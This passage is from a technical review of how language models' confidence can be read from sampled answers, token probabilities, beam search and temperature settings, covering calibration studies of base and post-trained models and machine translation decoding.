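| Samples | Standard error at 60% | Standard error at 90% | Chance that Sydney gets more votes | Average largest share at 50/50 |
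|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points | 17% | 62% |
| 30 | 9 points | 5 points | 10% | 57% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3 points | 2% | 54% |

Ten samples can distinguish a near-certain answer from an uncertain one, but they are too few to treat the share as a probability. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. When two answers are close in probability, chance partly determines which group is largest, so the largest group's share tends to overstate its answer's probability, as the last column shows. Averaging over thousands of questions doesn't remove this bias, and with ten samples it can make a calibrated model look overconfident.

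Drawing more samples from one prompt can't correct for the effect of its wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may distribute its answers quite differently when asked "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and when asked who succeeded him. The paper compares drawing six samples from the original wording with drawing one from each of six paraphrases. Using paraphrases improved AUROC, which the paper calls better calibration, but AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Mixing paraphrases also estimates a different quantity, the answer's average probability over several prompts.

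### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the four-step procedure on more than 60 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and drew 50 samples per question, so a probability of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

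Each prompt contained five solved examples, which also set the style of the reply. In the concise style, the model answered with a word, phrase or number. In the sentence style, it wrote a full sentence, and the examples varied in structure so that the model would word its answers in many different ways. In the chain-of-thought style, which the researchers used only for mathematics, it reasoned step by step before answering. Some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned even when prompted for a bare number, so the researchers discarded overlong replies in the concise style.

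They counted a question as correct if the largest group's answer matched the reference answer, and measured calibration with SmoothECE. This variant of expected calibration error (ECE) replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidence values, so a small change in confidence can't move an answer into a different bin. They fixed the width of the averaging at 0.05, which keeps the results close to those of ordinary ECE with bins of that width.

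Nearly all the base models were well calibrated in the concise and sentence styles, on all four sets of questions. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the largest, although earlier research on multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size. More accurate models were also no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The sentence style is the harder test, because the probability of any single text is a poor guide to the answer. Good calibration in that style suggests that calibration is a property of the answers and not of particular wordings.

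### How training on text could produce calibration

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the next token of real text, without explicitly scoring its confidence in an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by asking what a miscalibrated model could gain from a simple adjustment.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 70% on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Let $a^*$ be its top answer to a question and $c$ the probability it gives that answer. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every text that expresses $a^*$ by $e^{\tau}$ and rescales once over all texts:

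$$p'(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p(y \mid x)\,e^{\tau}/Z & \text{if } B(y) = a^* \\ p(y \mid x)/Z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = c\,e^{\tau} + 1 - c.$$

With $\tau = -0.44$, the confidence falls from 70% to 60%. The training loss is the average negative log-probability of the reference text, and the adjustment changes it by

$$-0.6\,\tau + \ln Z = 0.265 - 0.288 = -0.023$$

per question. The model has lowered its loss without learning anything new about the questions.

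The same calculation works for any confidence. At $\tau = 0$, the slope of the loss is $c$ minus the accuracy, so an overconfident model can reduce its loss with a negative $\tau$, and an underconfident one with a positive $\tau$. If confidence and accuracy match, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex, no other value of $\tau$ gives a lower loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss, where $\tau$ may depend on the confidence. They also prove that a model close to meeting one condition is close to meeting the other.

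Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that if a model could easily learn an adjustment that lowers its loss, it has already done so during pretraining. This is weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible one. Related theorems about other neural networks give the assumption some support, but nobody has proved it for language models. The researchers see the overconfidence of some image classifiers as consistent with it, because developers often keep training those classifiers for accuracy after the loss on new data has started to rise. Developers of language models tend to stop before that point.

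The remaining question is which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, but the adjustment applies to complete texts. Let $g(s)$ be the probability that a reply beginning with $s$ ends up expressing $a^*$. The adjusted probability of the next token $v$ is then

$$p'(v \mid s) = p(v \mid s)\cdot\frac{1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g(sv)}{1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g(s)},$$

where $sv$ is the text with $v$ added. In the Australian example where the four Canberra wordings begin differently, a model that needs to lower Canberra's probability has to lower "Canberra", "It's", "The" and "Australia's" as first tokens and raise "Sydney". It can do so only if it can foresee which openings lead to Canberra. It doesn't need to know that Canberra is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and the values of $g$.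 That shows the adjustment is easy to express when the model has those values, but not that training will find it.

Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the three steps, the equivalence between calibration and a loss that no such adjustment can lower. The other two are supported only by proofs of weaker claims, so the full argument remains a conjecture. It implies that a base model will be calibrated on a type of question if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, and if the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions. The argument also does not cover the runner-up answers. Calibrating the share of every possible answer would involve far more adjustments than a model could plausibly learn, so a 20% share for Sydney need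 not mean that Sydney is right one time in five.

### Step-by-step reasoning

A model that reasons before answering usually can't predict its answer beforehand. On both sets of mathematical problems, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. The questions were the same, so the difficulty of mathematics can't explain the difference.

The underconfidence comes from comparing the largest group's share of the runs with the accuracy of its answer. Suppose each run on a problem has a 60% chance of reaching the right number, and the failed runs make unrelated mistakes that lead to many different numbers. Out of 50 runs, about 30 agree on the right answer, and no wrong answer gets more than a few votes. The largest group is almost always right, but its share is only about 60%. That is the right confidence for a single run chosen at random,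 but far too low for the answer that wins the vote. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always correct but often had a weak lead.

Raising the confidence would lower the training loss, but to do so the model would have to favour lines of reasoning that lead to the right number before working out what that number is. To test whether this foresight matters, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on (a low-rank adapter) for each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each style of reply. Given only a GSM8K question, the add-on had to produce the model's own final answers in the same proportions. This requires no correct answers, so in principle one could predict calibration without labelled data. The models whose answers the add-ons reproduced well were also well calibrated. The poor cases were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model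 in the sentence style. These results support the mechanism but don't prove it, since they cover 15 combinations from one model family and one dataset.

Reinforcement learning may make early signals even less useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways on the same math problems. They measured how sharply the model concentrated its probability at the first token, and tested whether this predicted which problems it would solve by majority vote. The AUROC was 0.594 for the instruction-tuned starting model and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, then, the model's first-token probability tended to be more concentrated on problems it failed than on problems it solved. This is a crude measure of foresight, though, because it may largely reflect how the model usually opens a reply.

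### Instruction tuning and chat templates

Most people use post-trained models, not base models. Supervised fine-tuning, one kind of post-training, uses the same loss as pretraining on a new set of example replies. Other methods use a different objective. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The mechanism gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, though it doesn't rule it out.

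Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. With chain-of-thought, the post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. For a closer comparison, the researchers tested Mistral 7B, a version of it with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the other two were better, as the theory suggests.

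Developers usually introduce a chat template at the same stage. This is the fixed markup that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated its effect from that of the training by running six instruction-tuned models both with and without the template. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and took the probability of each answer letter as the confidence. When the reply is a single letter, repeated sampling would converge on the same number, so the results bear directly on the four-step procedure. Averaged over the six models, they were:

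| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Most of the increase in calibration error comes from the training, and the template adds a little. The increase varies widely between models. The ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.057 for the base model to 0.109 for the tuned model with its template, while that of Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.062 to 0.421. The Brier score also got worse on average, even though accuracy improved.

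Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template also affects the confidence models give when asked about a particular answer. Models gave higher confidence when the answer was in their own turn than when the same answer was in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, without retraining.

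Post-training also worsens calibration when replies are longer than one letter. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, used the average token probability as the confidence and found that Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 were all worse calibrated after post-training. When they had the base model score the post-trained model's replies, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it fell from 0.453 to 0.246, which is still a large error. They also tested intermediate versions of Olmo 2, which its developers publish, and found that every post-training stage they tested worsened calibration. This seems to conflict with the better result for supervised fine-tuning in the Mistral comparison, but that comparison measured confidence as a share of sampled answers, not as an average of token probabilities.

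When all samples give the same answer, the share that agree is 100% whether or not the answer is right, so it can't rank right answers above wrong ones. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples per question on TruthfulQA and counted how often they all fell into one group. For Qwen3 14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned one. In the Mistral family, the figure rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% for Tulu 3, which had both DPO and reinforcement learning, so the details of the training matter. The counts also depend heavily on the grouping rule. In Liu's main experiment, 40% of questions produced a single group when answers were grouped by overlapping word pairs, and 79% did when they were grouped by numerical representations of meaning.

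A much larger test had more favourable results. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), Müller, Popovič and colleagues collected 685,000 responses, many over a thousand tokens long, from up to 20 models on seven sets of mainly scientific and mathematical questions. For instruction-tuned and reasoning models, the share of agreeing answers among ten samples stayed well calibrated, but token probabilities did not. After instruction tuning, many models put nearly all their probability on a single answer letter. In some reasoning models, this is probably because the reasoning has already settled the answer.

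This result seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings on post-training and reasoning, partly because of how Müller and colleagues measured calibration. Their main comparison between methods uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if confidence were always 20 points too high. They also examined calibration plots and ECE, which do detect such an error, but used only 250 questions per dataset. They kept the temperature fixed, so their shares describe the decoder they used and may not match the model's own distribution. The safest reading is that agreement between samples often remains informative after post-training, but its numerical value needs checking for each model and task. Müller and colleagues also warn that the method fails when a model repeats the same mistake, when a question has several valid readings, or when the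 grouping is wrong.

### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

Developers could also train for calibration directly. The usual reward in reinforcement learning on questions with known answers is one for a correct reply and zero for an incorrect one. Eight wrong replies therefore earn nothing whether they all agree or all differ, and a model can settle on repeating one mistake. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, add a second reward based on agreement. For sample $j$, let $Q_j$ be one if the answer is correct and zero otherwise, and let $\hat p_j$ be the fraction of the other samples that agree with it. The total reward is

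$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\,\bigl[\,Q_j\,\hat p_j + (1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j)\,\bigr].$$

Suppose five of eight samples give the right answer. Each of these agrees with four of the other seven, so its agreement reward is 4/7, or 0.57. Wrong samples are rewarded for disagreement instead. If the three wrong samples share one answer, each disagrees with five others and gets 5/7, or 0.71. If they all differ, each gets 1. This second term can't replace the first, because eight different wrong answers would get as much reward from it as eight identical right ones. Yu and colleagues therefore start with a small weight $\lambda$ and increase it as correct answers become more common.

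They trained three models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets. The average ECE was:

| Model | Before this training | Correctness reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Ranking also improved, with Llama's average AUROC rising from 0.747 to 0.834. Average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of what the correctness reward alone achieved. That reward alone barely changed the models' calibration, so most of their calibration error existed before this training.

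These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the largest group's share, because Yu and colleagues convert semantic entropy into a confidence, $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$. For a question with two answers at 60% and 40%, this gives 0.51, while the largest group's share is 0.60. Part of the measured error may therefore come from the conversion. The training needs questions with known answers and access to the model's weights, so someone using a model through a commercial interface can't do it.

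## Reading confidence after beam search and other deterministic decoding

Some applications need a decoder that always gives the same output for the same prompt. Repeating the prompt then doesn't reveal the model's uncertainty, so users usually estimate confidence from the token probabilities of the single output. Beam search selects outputs for high probability, which makes that probability weaker evidence that the output is right. Most of the research on this effect comes from machine translation, where beam search was the standard decoder for years.

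### How beam search works

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out the procedure for a beam of width $n$:

1. Start with an empty text and a score of zero.
2. Extend every unfinished text with every token in the vocabulary, adding the token's log-probability to the score. Leave texts that already end in the end marker as they are.
3. Keep the $n$ texts with the highest scores and discard the rest.
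4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the highest-scoring text is a finished one, and return it.

Beam search with a width of one is greedy decoding. Stopping at step 4 is safe because every added token lowers a text's score, so no partial text still in the beam can end up with a higher score than the finished one. Beam search can still miss the most probable complete text, known as the mode, if it discarded the beginning of that text at an earlier step. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, separates such search errors from model errors, in which the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one.

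Beam search also favours short texts. Length normalisation offsets this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens:

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

Suppose one translation has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has eight tokens with a probability of 0.65 each. Their sequence probabilities are 0.063 and 0.032, so ordinary beam search ranks the short one higher. Length normalisation, which divides each sequence's log-probability by its number of tokens, gives scores of −0.69 and −0.43 and reverses the order.

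A normalised score can rise as a text grows, so the stopping rule in step 4 can now end the search too early. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, kept searching until no unfinished text could outscore the best finished one. This improved their translations by about 0.9 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches human translations. The normalised score is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so recovering the sequence probability requires multiplying the score by the length in tokens and then exponentiating.

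### The decline with wider beams

A wider beam finds more probable texts, and in older translation systems these were usually better translations too. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that this no longer held for neural systems. In almost all of the eight language pairs they tested, quality fell once the beam was wider than the best width, which ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). Length normalisation moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell beyond it, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

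Stahlberg and Byrne then asked what a perfect search would find. They first ran beam search and used its score as a bar to clear. A second search went through possible translations one branch at a time and abandoned any branch whose score fell below the bar. Scores can only fall as a text grows, so no abandoned branch could contain a better translation. Whenever the search found a more probable complete text, it raised the bar. The results for 2,169 English sentences translated into German were:

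| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the main model's most probable translation (the mode) was empty. This was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Beam search avoided these empty translations only because it failed to find the mode, which it missed for 53.6% of sentences even at a width of 100. A larger and better model had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences.

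An empty text can be the mode and still be unlikely. Suppose a model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 as the first token, and the most probable non-empty translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. That translation has a sequence probability of about 0.0008, so the empty text is the mode. Yet the model would produce it only about once in a thousand samples.

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) measured how often translation models produce an empty translation when sampled. (MAP decoding is the search for the mode, the model's most probable output.) They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples per sentence from each model's distribution. On the test sets, the empty translation appeared at least once for between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences,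 it appeared an average of 1.2 times in the 1,000 samples.

Beam search often produced translations that rarely appeared in samples from the model. Its output was among 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the German test sentences, and for only 5% to 8% of the Sinhala and Nepali ones. An output that never appears in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3%. For over 40% of the German test sentences, all 1,000 samples were different, so no translation was clearly more likely than the rest.

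The samples also matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while the beam outputs were usually too short. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the models had learned translation reasonably well and that the problems came largely from searching for the mode.

Single random samples scored lower than beam search on METEOR, a measure of similarity to human translations, averaging 22.4 across the test sets against 28.6. Eikema and Aziz got 28.8 with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which here meant drawing 30 samples and returning the one most similar to the others on average. This method is very unlikely to return an empty text, because an empty text resembles none of the other samples. It did better than beam search for Sinhala and Nepali but worse for German.

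### Competing explanations

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to length alone. A wider beam has more chances to include the end marker early, and the short translations it finds get higher model scores than longer ones. In their Chinese-to-English system, a beam of width 5 produced translations 87% as long as the human ones, which lowered their BLEU score by about 14%. After they trained a small network to predict the right length and penalised candidates that fell short of it, translations reached 98% to 99% of the human length, and widths around 40 had slightly higher BLEU scores than widths around 15.

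Stahlberg and Byrne doubted that correcting the length was enough. When they excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many outputs were still far too short. Exact search with length normalisation produced translations of about the right length, but it scored 36.4 BLEU on the sentences they could test, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search of width 10. Eikema and Aziz also point to a study by Zhang and colleagues (2020) of open-ended writing, which compared only texts of equal length and found that human ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell.

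A related explanation is that the end marker's own probability is wrong. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) tested six translation models and found that the end marker was much worse calibrated than other tokens. In one English-to-German model, only 60% of end markers predicted with 90% to 95% confidence were correct. Kumar and Sarawagi trained a correction that lowered the end marker's probability when the model had not yet attended to much of the source sentence, and also adjusted the other tokens. In five of the six models, the correction reduced the drop in translation quality at wider beam widths, though they measured this partly on data used to fit it. One of the six was a Transformer, the type of network that most language models now use. Its translations also got worse with wider beams even though its end marker was underconfident,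 so an overconfident end marker can't be the full explanation.

Ott and colleagues (2018), as Eikema and Aziz summarise their work, attributed the decline in translation quality with wider beams to copied text. Some "translations" in the training data repeat the source sentence, so the model learns to do this occasionally. The first copied word is improbable, but once a copy has begun, each further word is almost certain. Greedy decoding rarely starts a copy, while a wide beam can keep one long enough for its score to exceed the others. Yang and colleagues object that copied sentences occur only in European-language data, whereas the decline also occurs in Chinese-to-English translation. Copying can therefore make the decline worse, but the decline can also occur without it.

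Many sentences also have a large number of valid translations, which must share the available probability. If 1,000 good translations have a total probability of 90%, they average less than 0.1% each, and a single bad text with 0.2% may be more probable than any of them. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) tested this by comparing translation with grammatical error correction, which usually has few good outputs. They used the same kind of network for both tasks and measured how much different people's outputs for the same sentence varied.

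Grammar correction had none of the three problems. Quality levelled off instead of falling as the beam widened, beam search always found the mode at widths above 10, and the modes were adequate corrections. The most probable correction had an average probability of about 40%. In translation, even a beam of width 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. Within translation too, the more the human translations of a sentence differed, the less total probability the model gave its 100 best candidates.

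This is good evidence that the number of valid outputs matters, but the two tasks also differ in how much the output's length can vary. A corrected sentence mostly repeats the original, which nearly fixes its length, so a preference for short texts can do little harm. Short factual answers in a fixed format probably behave more like grammar correction than like translation. Letting the model word its answers freely would again split the probability among different wordings.

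Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, asked instead why small beams work so well. Their answer is that a small beam searches for something other than the mode. Let $u_t(v) = -\log p(v \mid s_t)$ be the surprisal of token $v$ at step $t$, which is high for improbable tokens. They prove that greedy decoding finds the text that maximises

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{t} \Bigl(u_t(y_t) - \min_{v} u_t(v)\Bigr)^2$$

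when $\lambda$ is very large, and that a similar formula for sets of texts gives beam search. The second term penalises every token that was much less probable than the best alternative at that step. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and the result is the mode. In the earlier example, if the most probable first token had a probability of 0.7, ending the text immediately would incur a penalty of $(\ln 700)^2$, or about 43, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

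On 1,000 English sentences translated into French, ordinary beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 and 14.7 at a width of 500. Adding penalties of this general kind brought the score at a width of 500 as high as 36.4. Meister and colleagues link the result to a cognitive science theory that people prefer sentences that spread information evenly. Their experiments only partly support that link, because the two penalties that measured evenness most directly worked least well. The results better fit the simpler explanation that small beams work because they rarely keep a very improbable token that leads to highly probable ones later.

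These explanations are compatible. When many outputs are valid, each good text has a low probability, so a text that is too short or copied can have the highest probability. A small beam usually discards such texts before they can be selected.

### Why the highest of many scores is weaker evidence

A decoder that returns the highest-scoring candidate favours texts whose probability the model overestimates. Kumar and Sarawagi give an example in which the right translation is "That's awesome". An ideal model would start with "That's" 70% of the time and "It's" 30% of the time, but the actual model gives 60% and 40%. Its probabilities for the second word are correct, at 0.6 for "awesome" after "That's" and 0.91 for "ok" after "It's". "It's ok" therefore scores 0.364 and "That's awesome" scores 0.36, so the decoder returns the wrong translation.

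| Text | Model's probability | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|
| "That's awesome" | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| "It's ok" | 0.364 | 0.273 |

Greedy decoding chooses "That's" and produces the correct translation. Beam search with a width of two returns "It's ok", which is wrong. The model's probability for "It's ok" is a third too high, and it scores higher than the correct translation only because of this error.

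The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose several texts are equally good, and the model's log-probability for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a text is chosen without looking at the scores, its error averages zero. But the probability of the highest-scoring text is typically 2.2 times too high with 10 candidates, 3.5 times with 100, and 5.1 times with 1,000. The texts in a real beam share many of their tokens, and therefore many of their errors, so the true effect is smaller. A sequence probability found with a beam of width 100 is still less reliable than the same probability found with a beam of width 5.

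The selected output's probability is too high by a larger factor when an input has many close competing outputs. Selection can therefore harm the ranking of outputs across inputs as well as calibration, whereas a constant factor would harm only calibration. For example, translations of ambiguous sentences may get too much confidence relative to translations of simple ones.

### Calibration on reference text and on generated text

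Researchers often test a translation model's calibration by giving it the beginning of a human translation and checking its probability for the next token. Even under these favourable conditions, Kumar and Sarawagi found that five of their six models were overconfident. The worst was an English-to-Vietnamese model, where tokens with an average confidence of 98% were correct 82% of the time. The sixth, a Transformer, was slightly underconfident. It was trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct token at 90% instead of 100%.

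When a model generates a translation, it predicts each token from its own earlier choices, which may be wrong. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, studied this in three language pairs. Models trained with label smoothing seemed well calibrated on human translations but were badly calibrated on text they generated themselves. Testing calibration on human translations can therefore miss the errors that matter to a user.

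Kumar and Sarawagi also proposed a confidence measure for complete translations, whose sequence probabilities are too small to interpret. They compared the beam output with 100 samples from the model and used the average BLEU score to predict the output's quality. For the five non-Transformer models, the predictions were off by an average of 2.5 to 7.3 BLEU points, and recalibrating the token probabilities reduced this to between 0.9 and 3.4. The method failed for the Transformer, whose samples were nearly identical. Comparing an output with samples can reveal a text that is probable yet unlike anything else the model would write, such as an empty translation, but it can't reveal a mistake that most of the samples share.

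### Ranking ability with language models

The translation studies used models built only for translation, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues tested general language models. They measured how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones under nine deterministic decoders. Their main experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The tasks were answering factual questions, summarizing news articles in one sentence, translating German into English, and solving programming problems.

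They used two scores, sequence probability and mean token entropy. Mean token entropy averages how widely the model spreads its probability at each position, so a low value means high confidence. Because some tasks had several quality measures, each decoder had seven prediction-rejection ratios (PRRs). The table gives their averages for sequence probability, multiplied by 100, and includes three further models from the paper's appendix. Contrastive search is a variant of greedy decoding that avoids repetition.

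| Model | Greedy | Beam search | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 24.6 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B RLHF | 23.6 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.5 | 26.5 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30.2 | 35.2 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.1 | 39.7 | 42.7 |

The averages printed for Llama 2 7B don't match the individual results, so the table uses averages recalculated from those results. The 13B and 14B models were not tested on summaries, so their averages aren't comparable with the others.

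Contrastive search considers only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step and picks the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v \mid s) - \alpha \max_{j} \mathrm{sim}(h_v, h_j),$$

where $h_v$ is the model's internal representation of token $v$, $h_j$ is that of an earlier token, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar the two are. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that it gives the best confidence on average. They suggest that repetition makes models overconfident, and found that contrastive search generally repeated itself least.

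Its lead over greedy decoding is too small to rely on in most of these models. It is at most one point in four of them, and in Llama 2 7B it disappears once the averages are corrected. The researchers also chose the best $\alpha$ for each task and quality measure, while greedy decoding had no setting to tune. The large lead in Llama 2 13B comes mostly from a set of only 164 programming problems.

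Sequence probability ranked outputs less accurately under beam search than under greedy decoding in five of the six models, and token entropy did so in all six. The large drop for Llama 3 may have a special cause, because beam search also made the outputs themselves much worse. Llama 3 solved 18.9% of the programming problems with beam search, against 39.6% with greedy decoding, and the BLEU score for translation in its supervised version fell from 40.2 to 19.0. A beam of width 3 to 7 doesn't normally reduce quality this much, so something specific to these models or to the setup may have spoiled the outputs.

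On the programming problems, PRR was negative for nearly every decoder in the three main models, so confidence tended to be higher for wrong programs. With sequence probability and greedy decoding, PRR was −11 for Llama 2, −31 for Llama 3 and −27 for Zephyr. Sequence probability favors short programs, but that can't be the only reason, because token entropy also gave negative values. Qwen2.5 14B had slightly positive values with most decoders. Users would therefore need to test a particular model before assuming that its more probable programs are more likely to work.

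These tests cover small models from 2023 and 2024, leave random sampling out of the main comparison and don't measure calibration.

### Decoders that change the token scores

Some deterministic decoders alter the model's token scores to improve the text. Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores of a much smaller "amateur" model, on the theory that the small model's preferences reveal typical mistakes. If $z^e_v$ and $z^a_v$ are the two models' scores for token $v$ before conversion to probabilities, the decoder uses

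$$(1-\beta)\,z^e_v - \beta\,z^a_v,$$

and rules out tokens that the larger model considers too improbable. The result no longer says how probable the larger model finds the token, but how much more strongly it favours the token than the smaller model does.

The effect of contrastive decoding on confidence depended heavily on the pair of models. With Llama 2 7B, it raised the PRR for one measure of translation quality from 19 to 50 but lowered the PRR for factual questions from 63 to 16. With Llama 3, the average over all tasks was −19 for sequence probability but +15 for token entropy.

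Two other methods aim to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final layer with earlier ones. Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) boosts tokens whose scores rise between an earlier layer and the last. It made the models more confident and lowered their token entropy. With sequence probability as the confidence measure, DoLa's average PRR for Llama 3 was 19.7, below greedy decoding's 23.6. For Zephyr it was 30.8, about the same as greedy decoding.

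Self-Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED) uses the model's earlier layers to adjust the final scores in small steps. With Llama 2 7B, it solved 47% of the programming problems, more than any other decoder, and answered factual questions about as well as greedy decoding. Yet its PRR on factual questions was −13, against 63 for greedy decoding. A decoder can therefore make the model's confidence useless even when the answers improve or stay about as good.

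The reported SLED scores can't be true sequence probabilities. Hashimoto and colleagues define their score as the negative log-probability, which is never below zero, but its averages for SLED run from about −1,700 to −4,200. Users of decoders like SLED can get a valid sequence probability by passing the finished text through the unaltered model and adding up the raw log-probabilities. The decoder's choice of text may still affect how well this probability ranks answers.

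### The effect of preference tuning

Hashimoto and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3 8B: one with supervised fine-tuning only, one with RLHF, and one with DPO. Beam search gave better rankings in more cases with the supervised version than with the RLHF version. The researchers suggest that RLHF makes token probabilities more extreme, so that beam search more easily finds poor outputs with high scores.

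RLHF tended to lower PRR on factual questions but raise it on translation, and did not make ranking worse overall. DPO improved PRR in fewer cases than RLHF did, perhaps because DPO pushes probability onto the single most likely token. The versions come from different developers and may differ in more than the tuning method, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better for confidence. Even so, a decoder chosen for its ranking ability on one version of a model needs testing again after further training.

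## Reading confidence after temperature changes and nucleus sampling

Many applications sample answers after lowering the temperature, cutting off unlikely tokens with top-p (nucleus) sampling, or both. These settings change some measures of confidence but not others. A model can therefore appear more confident after a change of settings even though its answers are no more likely to be correct.

### Four kinds of confidence

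Suppose a question has two possible answers of one token each. The model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and on questions like this its top answer is right 60% of the time. The table shows the confidence a user would read for the top answer at different temperatures, with the vote share taken over a very large number of samples.

| Temperature | Raw probability | Processed probability | Vote share | Chance of being right |
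|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 88% | 88% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 55% | 60% |

Temperature changes how often the decoder samples each text, but not the text's raw probability. At a low temperature, the decoder samples probable texts more often, so the average raw log-probability of the outputs rises. With long outputs, this can produce some of the selection effect seen in beam search.

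In this example, the processed probability and the vote share are accurate only at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, both are 28 percentage points too high. For a model that is already overconfident at temperature 1, a higher temperature would make both more accurate.

Confidence stated in words, such as "I'm 80% sure", is part of the output text. Temperature affects which number the model writes but doesn't rescale that number, so only an experiment can show how the stated confidence will change.

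Temperature never changes the order of the possible next tokens, since it raises all their probabilities to the same power. But it can change which of two questions has the more probable top answer. Suppose one question has two answers at 50% each, and another has one answer at 45% and five at 11% each. At temperature 0.5, the first question's top probability stays at 50%, while the second's rises to 77%. A temperature change can therefore affect how well the probabilities rank correct answers above wrong ones, as well as their calibration.

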